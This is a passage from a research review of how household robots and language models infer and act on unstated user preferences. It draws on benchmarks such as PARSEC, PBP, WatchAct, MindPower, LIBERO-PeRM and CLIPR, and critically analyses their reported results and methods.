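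These figures don't show that following a reason makes people more satisfied, because participants rated their own reasoning after each task, and someone pleased with the result may describe their choices as more purposeful than they were. The reasons also overlap. Keeping mugs by the kettle is convenient and suits the layout, so it is little evidence of which reason matters more. The placement of a rarely used tea strainer would be more informative, since someone who prioritizes coherence would probably keep it beside the tea, while someone who prioritizes convenience would probably leave the easy-to-reach spots for other things.

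On average, two participants agreed on where to put about half the objects in the kitchen and fewer than four in ten in the living room. Fashae and colleagues then used four participants' questionnaire answers as weights for a planner, which searched for the highest-scoring arrangement. From participants' earlier arrangements, the planner estimated where objects usually go and how often people use them, and it used GPT-4 for common sense. It matched the participant's own choice for 90% and 80% of objects in two kitchens, and for 60% and 40% in two living rooms. In both living rooms it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl, although both participants had put the pillow on the sofa.

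The study had only four participants and no comparison with a planner that used average weights, so it isn't clear how much personal weights helped. Kitchens may have been easier because people arrange them more similarly. The researchers also took the weights from questionnaires and left learning them from behaviour to future work. Still, a robot would need to estimate only four numbers, which a person could understand and correct.

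### What a half-filled shelf adds

When a robot arrives, the shelves usually already hold something. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* gives the example of a person who wants the peanut butter next to the bread and the other sandwich ingredients, and so puts it on different shelves on different days. These placements look inconsistent if the robot considers only which shelf was used. The robot can instead learn from past arrangements which items belong together, then check the current shelves to see where the bread is today.

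To test how well robots can combine the two, the researchers created a benchmark called PARSEC. Each participant arranged six sets of objects in a pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. This gave 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object across 15 environments. The researchers treated one of a participant's arrangements as the target and the other five as past observations, then removed different objects from the target to create about 110,000 test cases.

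The paper's own method, ContextSortLM, has a language model write rules for each past arrangement and merge them into one record. This record can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. The model then uses the record and the current contents to decide where to put an object. The table shows how often each method put an object exactly where the person had put it.

| Method | What it used | Correct |
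|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five past arrangements and the current contents | 59% |
| APRICOT, a system that normally asks the user questions, without the questions | Five past arrangements and the current contents | 53% |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement, chosen at random | 44% |
| ConSOR, a neural network trained on arrangements | The current contents | 37% in familiar environments, 31% in new types |

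The top three methods used the same version of GPT-4, so the difference between them doesn't come from the model. But TidyBot had no view of the current shelf and four fewer past arrangements than the two methods above it, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these disadvantages. All the scores are far below the 91.2% that TidyBot reached on its own benchmark. The researchers also found that a real person's fridge arrangements resembled one another less than arrangements that followed fixed rules.

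Counting exact matches also makes the methods look worse than they are. They were better at grouping objects than at choosing the right shelf, and when the shelves are identical, the person may care only about the grouping. The online raters, who saw each person's past arrangements, accepted most reasonable variations. They were stricter about places with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

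When the surfaces differed in type, 61% of raters said ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with 7% for APRICOT. On identical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better. However, the raters were judging strangers' preferences, and some said the preferences were unclear.

Because ContextSortLM allows several places for one object, it may record the fridge as an acceptable place for mugs after someone absent-mindedly leaves one there. The researchers plan to have it ignore such exceptions, but with only five observations a robot can't easily tell an accident from an occasional preference.

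### Learning from the room alone

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked out how a robot can infer preferences from the results of people's past decisions in a room, even if it has never seen anyone act there. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

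Their algorithm considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the room's current state:

P(room now | preference) = the sum of P(past | preference) over every past that leads to the room now

In an invented example, someone has walked ten times through a room with a vase in it. A careless person has a one in five chance of knocking the vase over on each crossing, and a careful person has a one in a hundred chance. The probability that the vase is still standing after ten crossings is 0.11 for the careless person and 0.90 for the careful one. If both types were equally likely at first, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that the person is careful from 0.5 to 0.89. If the vase were on a high shelf that nobody passed, it would be intact either way and provide no evidence.

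In Shah and colleagues' example, walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the room gives little evidence of whether Alice minds people walking on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that does show wear. If that carpet is pristine even though it lies on a route to somewhere people go, they have probably been avoiding it.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, two apples lay in a basket near some trees, and the robot inferred that it should pick more. In another, a toy train was still running and one of two spare batteries was gone. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train running, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the room would look much the same under either preference. A household robot could make a similar mistake with an empty biscuit tin, which could mean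 that someone likes biscuits or that they wanted to get rid of them.

The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Her behaviour gave no evidence about the vase, and the robot walked through it. A simpler method that penalized any change to the room avoided the vase. The original algorithm also avoided it when Alice's starting position was unknown, because its calculation then included routes on which she might have broken the vase.

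The robot also has to assume how long the person has been acting. If it assumes too long a period, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence of care, but two apples in a basket start to look like indifference to apples, because someone who wanted them would have picked more by now. If it assumes too short a period, almost any preference could explain the room.

Even if a robot infers the preferences correctly, it may not know when to act on them. The inferred preferences tend to be for leaving the room as it is, while most requests involve changing something. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward for the requested task and adjusted the weight given to each. They also warn that a robot might start picking apples when the user has asked for something else.

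The algorithm needs to know in advance how every action changes the world and which features might matter, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to infer which actions probably led to a given situation. From a single state, the system could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator. But those skills involved one simulated body over a short time, while a pantry may reflect years of decisions by several people.

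## Where current models fail between watching and acting

A robot that has watched a video of someone washing an apple can still serve them an unwashed one. It may have missed the washing or failed to recognise it as a preference. It may have recognised the preference but left it out of its plan, or planned to wash the apple and dropped it on the way to the sink. Each cause needs a different remedy, although the result is the same. Several recent benchmarks are designed to distinguish these causes by supplying the correct answer to one step and measuring how much the rest improves.

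### A test with unspoken preferences

The most detailed benchmark is Preference-based Planning (PBP), which includes the case of the fruit on the bed. Xu and colleagues built it in a household simulator with 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern how to perform a single action, such as filling a glass halfway or to the top. Another 135 concern which approach to take, mostly where to put or store things, and 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning surfaces before putting anything on them. The main experiments cover only placement and order, because the researchers consider these preferences harder to satisfy by copying what the person did.

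Each of the 5,000 test cases begins with three recordings of a simulated person doing chores. The recordings have no labels and may reflect several preferences, such as washing fruit before eating it and keeping toys in a box. The model then receives a new scene and an underspecified instruction. It has to work out which preference applies and write a list of actions that respects it. Some models watch video from the person's viewpoint, while others read an error-free log of the person's actions and a description of the scene.

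The behaviour in the recordings is synthetic. According to *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, the simulator picks a preference at random, adds suitable objects to a scene and has a rule-based planner act out the preference. This removes most of the lapses, full fridges and changes of mind that make real behaviour hard to interpret.

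The score is the edit distance (Levenshtein distance) between the model's plan and a reference plan. It is the smallest number of actions one must add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other. Suppose the reference plan is to go to the fridge, open it, take an apple, close the fridge, go to the sink, wash the apple, go to the table and put the apple on it. A plan that leaves out going to the sink and washing the apple has a distance of 2. If it also takes the apple to the counter instead of the table, two more actions need replacing and the distance is 4.

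Every action counts equally, so a plan that washes the apple but includes two pointless steps also scores 2, although the person would probably much prefer it to a plan that leaves the apple unwashed. Plan length also matters. The reference plans average 15.80 actions for placement preferences and 35.87 for ordering preferences.

### Planning with and without the preference

Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the direct condition, the model sees the demonstrations and writes a plan. In their two-stage method, Inferring the Unspoken (InTU), the model first names the preference and then plans from it. In the third condition, the researchers give the model the correct preference. The table shows the average edit distance for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which read logs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched video.

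| Model and type of preference | Plans directly | Names the preference, then plans | Plans from the correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, ordering | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| GPT-5.5, overall | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 |

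Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also read logs, scored within about one point of GPT-5.5 overall in every condition. In a separate check, all the language models followed the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the request.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is acquiring the preference, not planning with it. The placement results seem to support this, since the errors almost disappear when the model has the correct preference. But most of the avoidable error comes from failing to use information that the model could already extract from the demonstrations. Supplying the correct preference reduces GPT-5.5's overall error by 9.04. Having the model name the preference itself (the middle column) reduces the error by 6.55, or 72% of that amount, even though the model sees no more of the person's behaviour. The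 proportion for Gemini is also 72%.

Some of this improvement may come from extra information in the naming prompt, which lists every possible preference and so shows the model what kind of pattern to look for. The direct prompt asks for actions based on the user's observed behaviour but never mentions preferences. The first two columns therefore differ in more than whether the model writes the preference down.

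A test in the appendix separates some of these effects. Xu and colleagues told the model to infer the user's preference internally but output only the plan. Gemini's overall error fell from 16.62 to 10.14, which is more than three-quarters of the improvement from the full two-stage method. Naming the preference explicitly lowered the placement error only slightly further, from 4.56 to 4.28, but lowered the ordering error from 15.73 to between 12 and 13. The much smaller Llama 3 did slightly better on placement without naming the preference. The researchers don't print the prompt for this test, so it isn't clear whether it included the list.

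A designer could therefore get much of the benefit just by telling the model to consider what the person prefers, although a written preference is easier for them to check.

One failure in the study was that Gemini often skipped washing fruit when it planned directly, even though the demonstrations showed someone washing it before cutting it. In the two-stage method, Gemini first wrote that the user goes to the sink before using the knife, and was then much more likely to include the sink in its plan. Gemini saw one frame per second, so a short rinse would have filled only a few frames, but it could evidently find the washing in them when the prompt asked for a preference.

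### The errors that remain

Even when given the correct preference, GPT-5.5 produced plans for ordering tasks that needed an average of 9.77 edits, more than a quarter of the length of the reference plan. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of planning long tasks, but the scoring method may account for some of the edits. Under the same condition, the four strongest models all scored between 9.17 and 10.24 on ordering, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 10.31. If planning ability were the main limit, scores would probably vary more across models of different ages and from different companies.

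A preference for cleaning after cooking doesn't determine which surface to clean first. But the benchmark compares each answer with one reference plan, and for ordering preferences it enforces the order strictly. Some of the remaining edits may therefore be choices the person would have accepted. To find out, the researchers could check only whether the plan satisfies the preference, or have people judge the plans.

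### What the demonstrations add

The next table shows how often each model named the correct preference, with the three demonstrations and without any.

| Model and type of preference | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 92.48% | 82.01% |
| GPT-5.5, ordering | 78.01% | 18.71% |
| GPT-5.5, overall | 85.25% | 50.36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 63.28% | 31.92% |
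| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | 52.10% | 14.28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall | 57.69% | 23.10% |

Xu and colleagues take the overall drop in performance without demonstrations as evidence that the models rely on the person's behaviour. This evidence is convincing for ordering but weaker for placement, where GPT-5.5 got 82% right without seeing the person do anything. If the benchmark had included as many people who keep eggs in the pantry as people who keep them in the fridge, common sense could have predicted the right place in only about half of those cases. So most of the placement preferences are probably conventional, or can be inferred from the instruction and scene. A stricter test would reverse the preferences while keeping the scenes the same, as *LUDIUS* did with household rules.

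The 82% also helps explain the errors in direct planning. GPT-5.5 could usually choose the right placement preference from the list with no evidence about the person. But when it planned directly from the demonstrations, its placement plans still needed 6.07 edits on average, more than a third of the reference length, so not knowing the preference can't account for most of the errors.

Naming mistakes don't easily account for all the errors in the two-stage method either. GPT-5.5 named the wrong placement preference in 7.5% of cases. If its plans after correct answers were as good as those it made when the researchers supplied the preference, the plans based on wrong answers would need about 30 edits each to produce the overall average of 2.41, and 30 edits is almost twice the length of a typical reference plan. Its plans were probably somewhat worse even after correct answers, perhaps because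 it stated the preference less precisely than the official label does.

The results for older models need more caution because the two versions of the paper describe different tests. In the 2025 version, demonstrations are labelled, and models tested without them still receive the final sequence of actions. In the 2026 version, demonstrations are unlabelled, and models tested without them receive only the instruction and scene. Yet five older models have identical scores in both versions, so they may have been tested differently from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. If the newer models had also received the final sequence, the 82% would partly reflect recognising a preference from one example. Their low ordering scores make this less likely, since the sequence would have shown the order of the tasks.

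Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Llama 3 and EILEV, a model built to learn from video examples, with one, two, three or five demonstrations. Both naming and planning generally improved with more demonstrations, but by less each time. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern when each demonstration supports the same preference, as with the three washed apples. But EILEV sometimes did worse with five than with three. Extra demonstrations would not, on average, reduce the accuracy of an observer who used the evidence correctly. The researchers suggest that the additional video frames acted as noise.

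### Video and a change of room

GPT-5.5's accuracy at naming preferences from logs was 28 percentage points higher than Gemini's from video. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the difficulty of interpreting video. But the comparison also involves two different models, because the researchers tested GPT-5.5 only on logs, though it can accept video. The 2025 version makes a closer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo named 77% of preferences correctly from logs, while GPT-4V, a version of the same model that accepts images, named 43% from sampled video frames. This supports the researchers' explanation, although better video models have since narrowed the gap.

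The naming scores in the table above come from tests in new rooms. Xu and colleagues also ran tests in the same room as the demonstrations, with the same objects.

| Model | Placement, same room | Placement, new room | Ordering, same room | Ordering, new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (logs) | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (logs) | 95.2% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 65.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 52.1% |
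| EILEV (video) | 46.9% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 32.7% |

The researchers suggest that video models partly associate a preference with the room where it was shown. Gemini's loss of 16 points on ordering fits this explanation. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which read logs instead of seeing images, lost 9 and 10 points, so the room's appearance can't be the only cause. The new scenes also contain different objects, and a model that reads logs still has to infer whether a rule about plates applies to bowls. EILEV lost only 5 points, fewer than either of the models that read logs.

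The paper also claims that stated preferences carry over to unfamiliar rooms better than direct imitation does. This test can't show that, because it measures only whether the model names the preference correctly. Testing the claim would require comparing direct and two-stage plans in both the same room and new rooms.

Changing the room barely reduced placement performance, except with EILEV. For GPT-5.5, this may be another effect of common sense, since the model can identify most of the placement preferences without any demonstrations and so loses little when the demonstrations come from another room.

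### Video of real people

PBP has no human scores, so it doesn't show how many of its preferences a careful viewer could identify. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides human scores for a related task. It pairs 3,000 videos of real people with instructions for a robot arm, such as putting objects back where they came from or finishing a task the person had started. The model watches the video and writes a plan, and software checks whether the plan would produce the right result. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 36.8% of the plans right, while four human annotators averaged 97.1%.

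This benchmark mostly tests whether a model can follow events and infer goals, not whether it can infer lasting preferences, so it helps show how much trouble begins before any inference about preferences. In one group of tasks, which only required reproducing the sequence of actions in the video, Gemini was correct 30.0% of the time and people 96.7%. When the robot had to infer something unstated from a gesture or an ambiguous reference such as "that one", Gemini scored 32.4% and people 95.0%. A model that often can't reconstruct who moved what will struggle to learn preferences from those movements.

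The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 36.7% to 7.2% as the required plan grew from two actions to six. The model also did 11 to 20 points worse when the instruction described positions from the person's point of view, such as "on the human's left", than when it described them from the camera's. People at home usually give directions from their own point of view.

In the researchers' scripted videos, which averaged 24 seconds, actors performed clear actions one after another. Ordinary household behaviour would probably be harder to follow. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) instead uses records based on real users' daily lives, although its researchers planted clues in them. It tested 54 language models, without robots, on tasks that included inferring unstated preferences. Records of behaviour helped the models much more than written descriptions of the user did. Even with ideal access to the user's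 history, the best model reached only 73.2% accuracy, which suggests that models have difficulties beyond reading video.

### Inferring hidden goals

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can work out a person's goal from a video and then help. It uses 590 scenes created in two household simulators. In one scene, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves, and David moves it to the fridge. Alice returns and walks around, apparently searching. The robot should infer that she wants the apple and believes it is still on the table, then take it out of the fridge and give it to her. In other scenes, the robot should infer the goal from failed attempts to reach something or from conversation.

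The model has to describe what happened and the beliefs and goals involved, then choose a course of action and list the steps. The table gives two of the scores. The decision score measures how close in meaning the model's chosen course of action is to the reference answer, and the action score is the share of reference steps that the model's list contains.

| | Decision score | Action score |
|---|---|---|
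| People | 56.66 | 26.26% |
| MindPower's trained model | 47.12 | 15.40% |
| GPT-4o | 34.35 | 2.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87 | 2.54% |

The nine human participants produced only about a quarter of the reference steps, which suggests that the action score rejects many reasonable answers. The score also rewards using the expected commands, and three open-weight models scored zero mainly because they wrote commands such as "scan" that the system could not carry out. The trained model learned from other scenes in the same dataset, many of which share a script where one person moves an object and another comes looking for it. Its lead over GPT-4o may partly reflect familiarity with this format.

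Models often guessed a goal from the type of room and gave too little weight to what the person did. In a kitchen, a model might predict that someone searching for a missing object was about to clean. When a man in a wheelchair tried to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o inferred that he wanted to open the fridge. A household robot that inferred preferences this way would attribute conventional preferences to everyone in a given room.

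Open-weight models did much better in scenes with dialogue, sometimes exceeding the human scores. This result, like GPT-5.5's results on action logs, suggests that models infer better when the relevant evidence is already in words.

When Zhang and colleagues also removed the intermediate reasoning about beliefs and goals, GPT-4o's action score fell from 2.91% to 0.82%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 0.90%. These results are consistent with PBP, where naming a preference helped, but all three scores are so low that the comparison is weak evidence.

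In these tests, the model watches the whole video before it responds. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts similar scenes into a running simulation, where the robot also has to decide when to help. If a person is wrong about where the apple is but doesn't need it, the robot should do nothing. Vision-language models that responded directly to each new observation intervened correctly less than 12.05% of the time and completed less than 3.80% of the tasks. The paper's own system, which keeps a separate record of the facts and of what each person believes, intervened correctly 36.63% of the time and completed 14.36% of the tasks.

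*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models in a simulated home where agents with different information worked together. On the hardest tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about the other agents' beliefs, but all seven scored zero on completing the tasks reliably over repeated attempts. Reliable completion is a much stricter standard than answering one question, and a task can fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. But the result fits the evidence from PBP that a model may be able to state something about a person and then not use it when deciding what to do.

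### Carrying out a stated preference

In PBP, washing an apple takes one line of text. A real robot has to grip the apple, carry it to the sink and avoid knocking over nearby glasses. The near-zero placement error when the preference is known therefore shows that a model can write a suitable plan, but not that a robot can carry it out.

*WatchAct* tested execution separately from planning by giving robot control models the correct plan, one step at a time. The best model, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0.5, completed 21.5% of the tasks in simulation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the plans, the success rate fell to 16.3% in simulation, and it was 14.0% when the same two models controlled a real robot arm.

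*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether control models can follow preferences about how to do a task. The robot receives the preference in words alongside the task, so it doesn't have to infer anything from behaviour. The benchmark has 37 individual preferences of three types. Some concern motion, such as moving faster or keeping away from part of the table, and others concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The rest describe the user, and the robot has to choose an object or place to match. For example, if the user likes to protect the table, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

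The researchers scored task completion separately from preference satisfaction. Each attempt scored 0, 25%, 75% or 100% for satisfaction, and a failed task always scored 0. With no preference in the prompt, π0.5 completed 97.6% of the tasks. When the prompt stated a preference about technique, it completed every task but mostly didn't follow the preference, averaging only 25% for satisfaction. The table shows average satisfaction before and after the researchers trained π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

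| Type of preference | Before training | After training, familiar layouts | After training, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Technique | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User description | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Overall | 37.9% | 82.5% | 28.4% |

The overall figure before training is higher than the figures for all three types, which no average of them could be, so it must contain an error or come from a different calculation. The separate rows for each type are safer to rely on. They show a large improvement with training that mostly disappears when the layout changes.

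The new layouts seem to reduce the robot's ability to complete the task more than its ability to follow the preference. After training, π0.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks in familiar layouts but only 37.5% in new ones. Among completed tasks, average preference satisfaction was about 97% in familiar layouts and 76% in new ones, calculated by dividing overall satisfaction by the completion rate.

Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, π0.5 satisfied both only 25.0% of the time. Even a simple household request could involve several preferences, such as using the blue mug, holding it by the handle and keeping it away from the laptop.

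Newer models can also recognise what a situation calls for without acting on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot. *RobotValues* found a similar problem in smaller models. The GPT-6 Astra example doesn't show how often this happens, and avoiding a hazard isn't the same as respecting a preference, but it gives some reason to test newer models on what they do as well as what they can describe.

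In *LIBERO-PeRM*, with the same total number of demonstrations, π0.5 learned preferences better from a few in each of five layouts than from many in each of two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks that showed no preference also helped, probably because they let the model separate the preference from the task and the room. A household robot will usually see its owner in only one home, so its manufacturer would have to provide most of the variety in layouts before the robot arrives.

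## Asking the user about what observation leaves open

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding it through the motion several times. The cup always stays upright, but its distance from a laptop on the table varies. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that the robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. Most methods assume the person doesn't care, so the robot may later carry coffee right past the laptop.

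The usual choice model has a single β for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁ × θ₁ × φ₁ + β₂ × θ₂ × φ₂ + …)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each φ (phi) is the total of one feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop. Each θ (theta) is that feature's reward weight, or how much the person cares about it, and each β (beta) is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Because every β is multiplied by its θ, an observer can infer their product from behaviour but not the two numbers separately.

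In an invented example, two paths are identical except that one passes close to the laptop and the other keeps clear of it.

| The person | Value of keeping clear (θ × φ) | Attention (β) | Product | Chance of taking the clear path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and pays attention | 2 points | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Cares but pays little attention | 2 points | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Cares slightly and pays attention | 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
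| Cares but pays no attention | 2 points | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Is indifferent | 0 points | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The two people at 62% behave alike, but they would want different things from a robot. Suppose keeping clear of the laptop on another table required a detour that lost 1 point. The robot should take the detour for the person who values keeping clear at 2 points, but not for the one who values it at 0.5. If the robot uses one wrong β for all features, its ranking of paths is unaffected once it has enough data. But a wrong β for a single feature changes that feature's weight relative to the others, which can change the ranking.

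### Finding out what the person neglected

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), assumes that people keep a feature steady if they are controlling it. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It can't compare these figures directly, because centimetres from a laptop and degrees of tilt are on different scales, and some features vary more than others whatever the person does. The researchers therefore simulate people who attend to different combinations of features and record how much each feature varies when a person attends to it and when they don't.

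Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person neglected a feature. If the observed variation in laptop distance is eight times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who pays attention to it, a prior of 0.50 rises to 0.89. With four features, ASQ does this for all 16 combinations of neglected features and picks the most probable. It treats the features' variations as independent, although moving the cup away from the laptop may bring it closer to a person.

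The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. Indifference and inattention both make the distance vary in the earlier demonstrations, but the new ones can separate them, because someone who cares about the laptop should now steer clear of it, while someone who is indifferent has no reason to. However, indifferent people may also steer clear just because the robot mentioned the laptop, which would make their indifference look like a preference.

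When the robot learns from both sets of demonstrations, it gives each feature a high β in the set where the person probably attended to it and a low β in the other. It therefore learns how upright to keep the cup mainly from the original demonstrations, and how far to stay from the laptop mainly from the new ones. Without this weighting, it would also count the careless passes in the original demonstrations as evidence about that distance.

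To avoid pointless questions, ASQ first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that don't matter to the task. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring it, and to remove it when in doubt. This makes sense for a fork lying on the table, but it also means that the robot won't ask about unusual preferences, which it is least likely to guess correctly.

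In simulation, ASQ started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and requested up to five more. It learned a better reward function than a baseline that asked about randomly chosen features. When the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, the robot did well even before asking, because paths that were good in other ways could also happen to keep the cup at a good height.

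### What the explanations achieved

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. In one task the robot had not learned to keep away from the laptop, and in the other it had not learned to keep away from people. Each person gave three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed the path it would currently take before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

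The researchers measured how good the robot's chosen paths were before and after the new demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available paths. The score rose by 0.021 on average with explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. The advantage of explanations was statistically significant but small, about 4% of the scale.

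The explanations also always named the right feature, because the researchers chose it themselves instead of using ASQ's test. A robot that sometimes asked about the wrong feature would presumably do worse.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the reweighting. Without it, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, much as in the other two. When the researchers applied the same reweighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But in practice, a robot can justify the reweighting only if it has told the person what to focus on. The explanations did change what people did. Participants who received them mostly reported emphasizing the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the reported workload, and participants were split on which condition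 they preferred.

The study doesn't test whether the robot can distinguish indifference from inattention, because the researchers told participants that all four goals mattered, including staying away from the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter. For a household robot, it may be better to start with that question, since a user who says no doesn't have to demonstrate anything.

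### Comparing two paths

A person who had trouble watching the cup and the laptop at the same time may have the same trouble if the robot asks for another demonstration. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), instead has the robot generate two paths and ask the person which one they prefer.

The robot needs a prior over the reward weights before it can choose useful questions. If this prior comes straight from the demonstrations, the robot may wrongly infer from the varying distances that the laptop doesn't matter. It would then have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake. The new method instead divides the features into three groups.

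| What the robot has concluded about a feature | Prior for the feature's weight |
|---|---|
| The person controlled it consistently | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| It matters to the task, but the person neglected it | Flat, so that no value is favoured |
| It doesn't matter to the task | Concentrated near zero |

A language model assesses each feature's relevance ten times. The more often it labels a feature irrelevant, the more tightly the prior on that feature's weight is concentrated near zero.

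The robot then picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty before the answer − average uncertainty after it

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the person values the clear path at 2 points and that the person is indifferent. Its uncertainty is then 1 bit. With β at 1, asking the person to choose between the near path and the clear one would reduce this to 0.87 bits on average, a gain of 0.13. If the paths differed twice as much in their distance from the laptop, the gain would be 0.26. A choice between two paths at the same distance would give no information about the laptop. Since the flat prior leaves the most uncertainty about neglected features, the robot automatically favours questions about them.

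Merker and colleagues compared this with standard preference learning, which starts from the uncorrected demonstrations, across two simulated scenes and 20 combinations of neglected features. The new prior improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a case where a robot carrying a sharp utensil had not learned to stay away from a person or to avoid pointing it at them. When the robot wrongly inferred that someone had neglected a feature, it discarded good evidence and started with a worse prior.

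Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The four conditions used either the standard or the new prior, with or without an explanation of what to focus on. The new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. As before, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis and told participants what the robot should do. A simulated person provided the faulty demonstrations. The study therefore measured how well people convey goals they were given, which may be easier than working out their own.

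When people are told to focus on one feature, their answers reveal little about how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score later declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Participants rated the physical effort of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm in the other study. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly. Participants watched the paths on a screen because a real robot might be dangerous if it followed a bad path. In a home, the robot would need a way to show both options safely.

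### Learning rules through conversation

Asking users to choose between paths suits preferences about movement, but people can state many household preferences in words. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that asks questions and turns the answers into a short list of rules.

CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, each with several possible actions but no indication of which the user would prefer. For a request for a drink with a sandwich, the options might include iced green tea, water and coffee. A language model looks for ways the options differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks the user about those the conversation hasn't covered. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on the number of questions. It then writes rules such as "Always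 serve drinks cold."

CLIPR tracks how many of its decisions match the user's preferences. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model can examine the failures, ask another question and propose a revised rule. CLIPR adopts the revision only if it does at least as well as the current rule on decisions the user has already judged. This check is meant to stop one confusing answer from ruining rules that work.

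Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three datasets. AmbiK contains ambiguous kitchen requests, Housekeep concerns where to put misplaced objects, and Mobile Manipulation concerns which object to fetch. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action, averaged over four language models.

| Method | What it learned from | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
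| CLIPR | Conversation, turned into rules | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE | Conversation, kept as a transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| CIPHER | Corrections to its choices | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | Examples with the right answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| TidyBot | Examples with the right answers, turned into rules | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| No personal information | Nothing | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

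On AmbiK, examples with answers were almost as useful as a conversation, but on Mobile Manipulation they were no better than having no personal information. The preferences in Mobile Manipulation are complete rankings within ten categories of object, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Eleven examples can reveal only a small part of those rankings, whereas a user can state a whole ranking in one answer. Asking is probably most useful for preferences like these, which would take a long time to observe.

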